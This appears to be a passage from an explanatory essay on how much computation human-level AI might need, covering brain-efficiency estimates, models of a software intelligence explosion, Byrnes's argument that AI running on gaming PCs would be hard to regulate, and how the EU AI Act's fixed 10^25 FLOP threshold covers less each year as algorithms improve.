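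Cannell's own figures show that a machine could think much faster than a person without being any more efficient. *Brain Efficiency* describes an artificial brain that uses 10 watts running at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 steps per second. At a million steps per second, it would use about 10 kilowatts, and each square centimetre of its surface would give off about as much heat as a current graphics processor. It would do 1,000 hours of thinking in an hour, for $1.50 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a billion steps per second, it would use 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the sun.

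Nobody can build the faster version yet, because today's graphics processors can't fetch data from memory quickly enough to run a brain-sized network at anything like that speed. They are better suited to running many copies at once. Cannell estimates that the 1,000 processors needed to hold one such network could run about 1,000 copies of it. None of this requires machines to be more efficient than brains.

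### How much better could the software get?

Cannell doubts that software could suddenly improve by many orders of magnitude. He argues that evolution explored ways to build intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several separate lineages. Human researchers, he adds, rediscovered those solutions as neural networks. He also says that video game programmers quickly learned to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware, and that engineers are unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an old Atari console.

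The evidence from evolution makes it less likely that a much better method is easy to find, but it can't rule one out. The video game example is weaker, because other fields have taken much longer to exhaust their possibilities. People had been looking for faster ways to multiply large matrices since 1969, yet OpenAI's proof of October 2026 lowered the exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, are much more optimistic about software, estimating that it could become about twelve orders of magnitude more efficient at training. Suppose the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A person's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the first five orders of magnitude would only make AI training as efficient as human learning. Human learning is an existence proof that those five are possible, provided that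 researchers can find a starting point equivalent to a newborn's brain.

The other seven orders of magnitude are improvements beyond the brain, so they depend on an efficiency claim, and the evidence for them is thin. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) contains a similar estimate. One of its authors explained that he had asked various people how software might surpass the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and he called the results "especially speculative".

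Having room to improve doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, and that better software increases the amount of research it can do in proportion. If each doubling of total research effort produces r doublings of software efficiency, then:

speed of progress ∝ (improvement so far)^(1 − 1/r)

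Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for r. In this simple model, progress would then be about 7 times as fast as at the start after five orders of magnitude of improvement, and 100 times as fast after twelve. If r is 0.8, progress would instead be 18 times slower than at the start after five orders of magnitude. The estimate has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could speed up or slow down. The model also leaves out chip shortages and the months it takes to train each new system.

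If r is high enough, matching human learning alone would bring a considerable acceleration. The efficiency claim matters mainly for how much further the acceleration could go.

### Could human-level AI run on a gaming PC?

Byrnes estimated how much computation human-level AI would need partly to learn whether governments could control it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he notes that some people hope regulation and monitoring will stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Their hope is more plausible if the system needs thousands of specialised chips than if it runs on a gaming PC. By January 2023, about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had apparently been sold, mostly to individuals.

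He gave a 75% chance that one of these cards would be enough, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would take about 3,600 of the cards.

The existence proof alone supports a conclusion close to Byrnes's. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, twelve cards are fast enough. At Byrnes's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about one would be, though Cannell's objection about slow memory raises the number to about 100. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would take about 1,200. The authorities would notice a hundred cards more easily than one, but a large data centre has far more than a hundred. All these figures assume that people have learned to match the brain's methods. Until they do, the requirement could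 be much higher.

Yudkowsky goes much further. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. This is purely an efficiency claim, and Byrnes knows of no written justification for it. One objection is that a 286 couldn't perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. A mind that only read text wouldn't have that problem, but it would still have to fit its knowledge into at most 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes doubts is enough.

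Byrnes doesn't think regulators need to settle whether human-level AI could run on a 286. If it can run on one gaming PC, it will be very hard to control either way.

Byrnes also considers the reply that large companies would always have smarter AI than someone with one PC, and could use it to protect everyone else. He isn't reassured, because he thinks a system's ability to make a deadly virus depends on its own capability, not on whether a rival is more capable. The companies might also fail to use their advantage. He points out that people still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, though many clever people and powerful institutions could have worked on a ban.

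### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Legislators care about what a model can do, and the figure is a rough substitute for that.

Algorithmic progress makes the substitute worse each year. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result falls threefold a year, the rate Davidson and colleagues use:

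| Years from now | Compute needed for what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | Compute needed today to match a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

The largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, by the estimate given earlier. At this rate, someone could train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold in about four and a half years. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured on small models, it would take about seven and a half years. Meanwhile, the law will probably cover more models each year, because companies keep using more compute. But models below the threshold would also have more of the abilities that worried legislators.

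The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms and designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. But as the threshold falls, it covers a growing number of ordinary developers. After five years, it would have to be about 4 × 10²² FLOP to cover the same abilities, which 190 RTX 4090s at full speed could perform in a month.

Even if machines never learn more efficiently than the brain, a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may be too high to cover all human-level AI. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twenty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Byrnes's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, however, the total is about 10²⁶ FLOP, and human-level AI would fall below the threshold only if it learned more efficiently than people do.

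Byrnes's essay also suggests that controlling training might not be enough, because he expects that trained models will eventually leak and that people will be able to adapt them with far less compute than training took.
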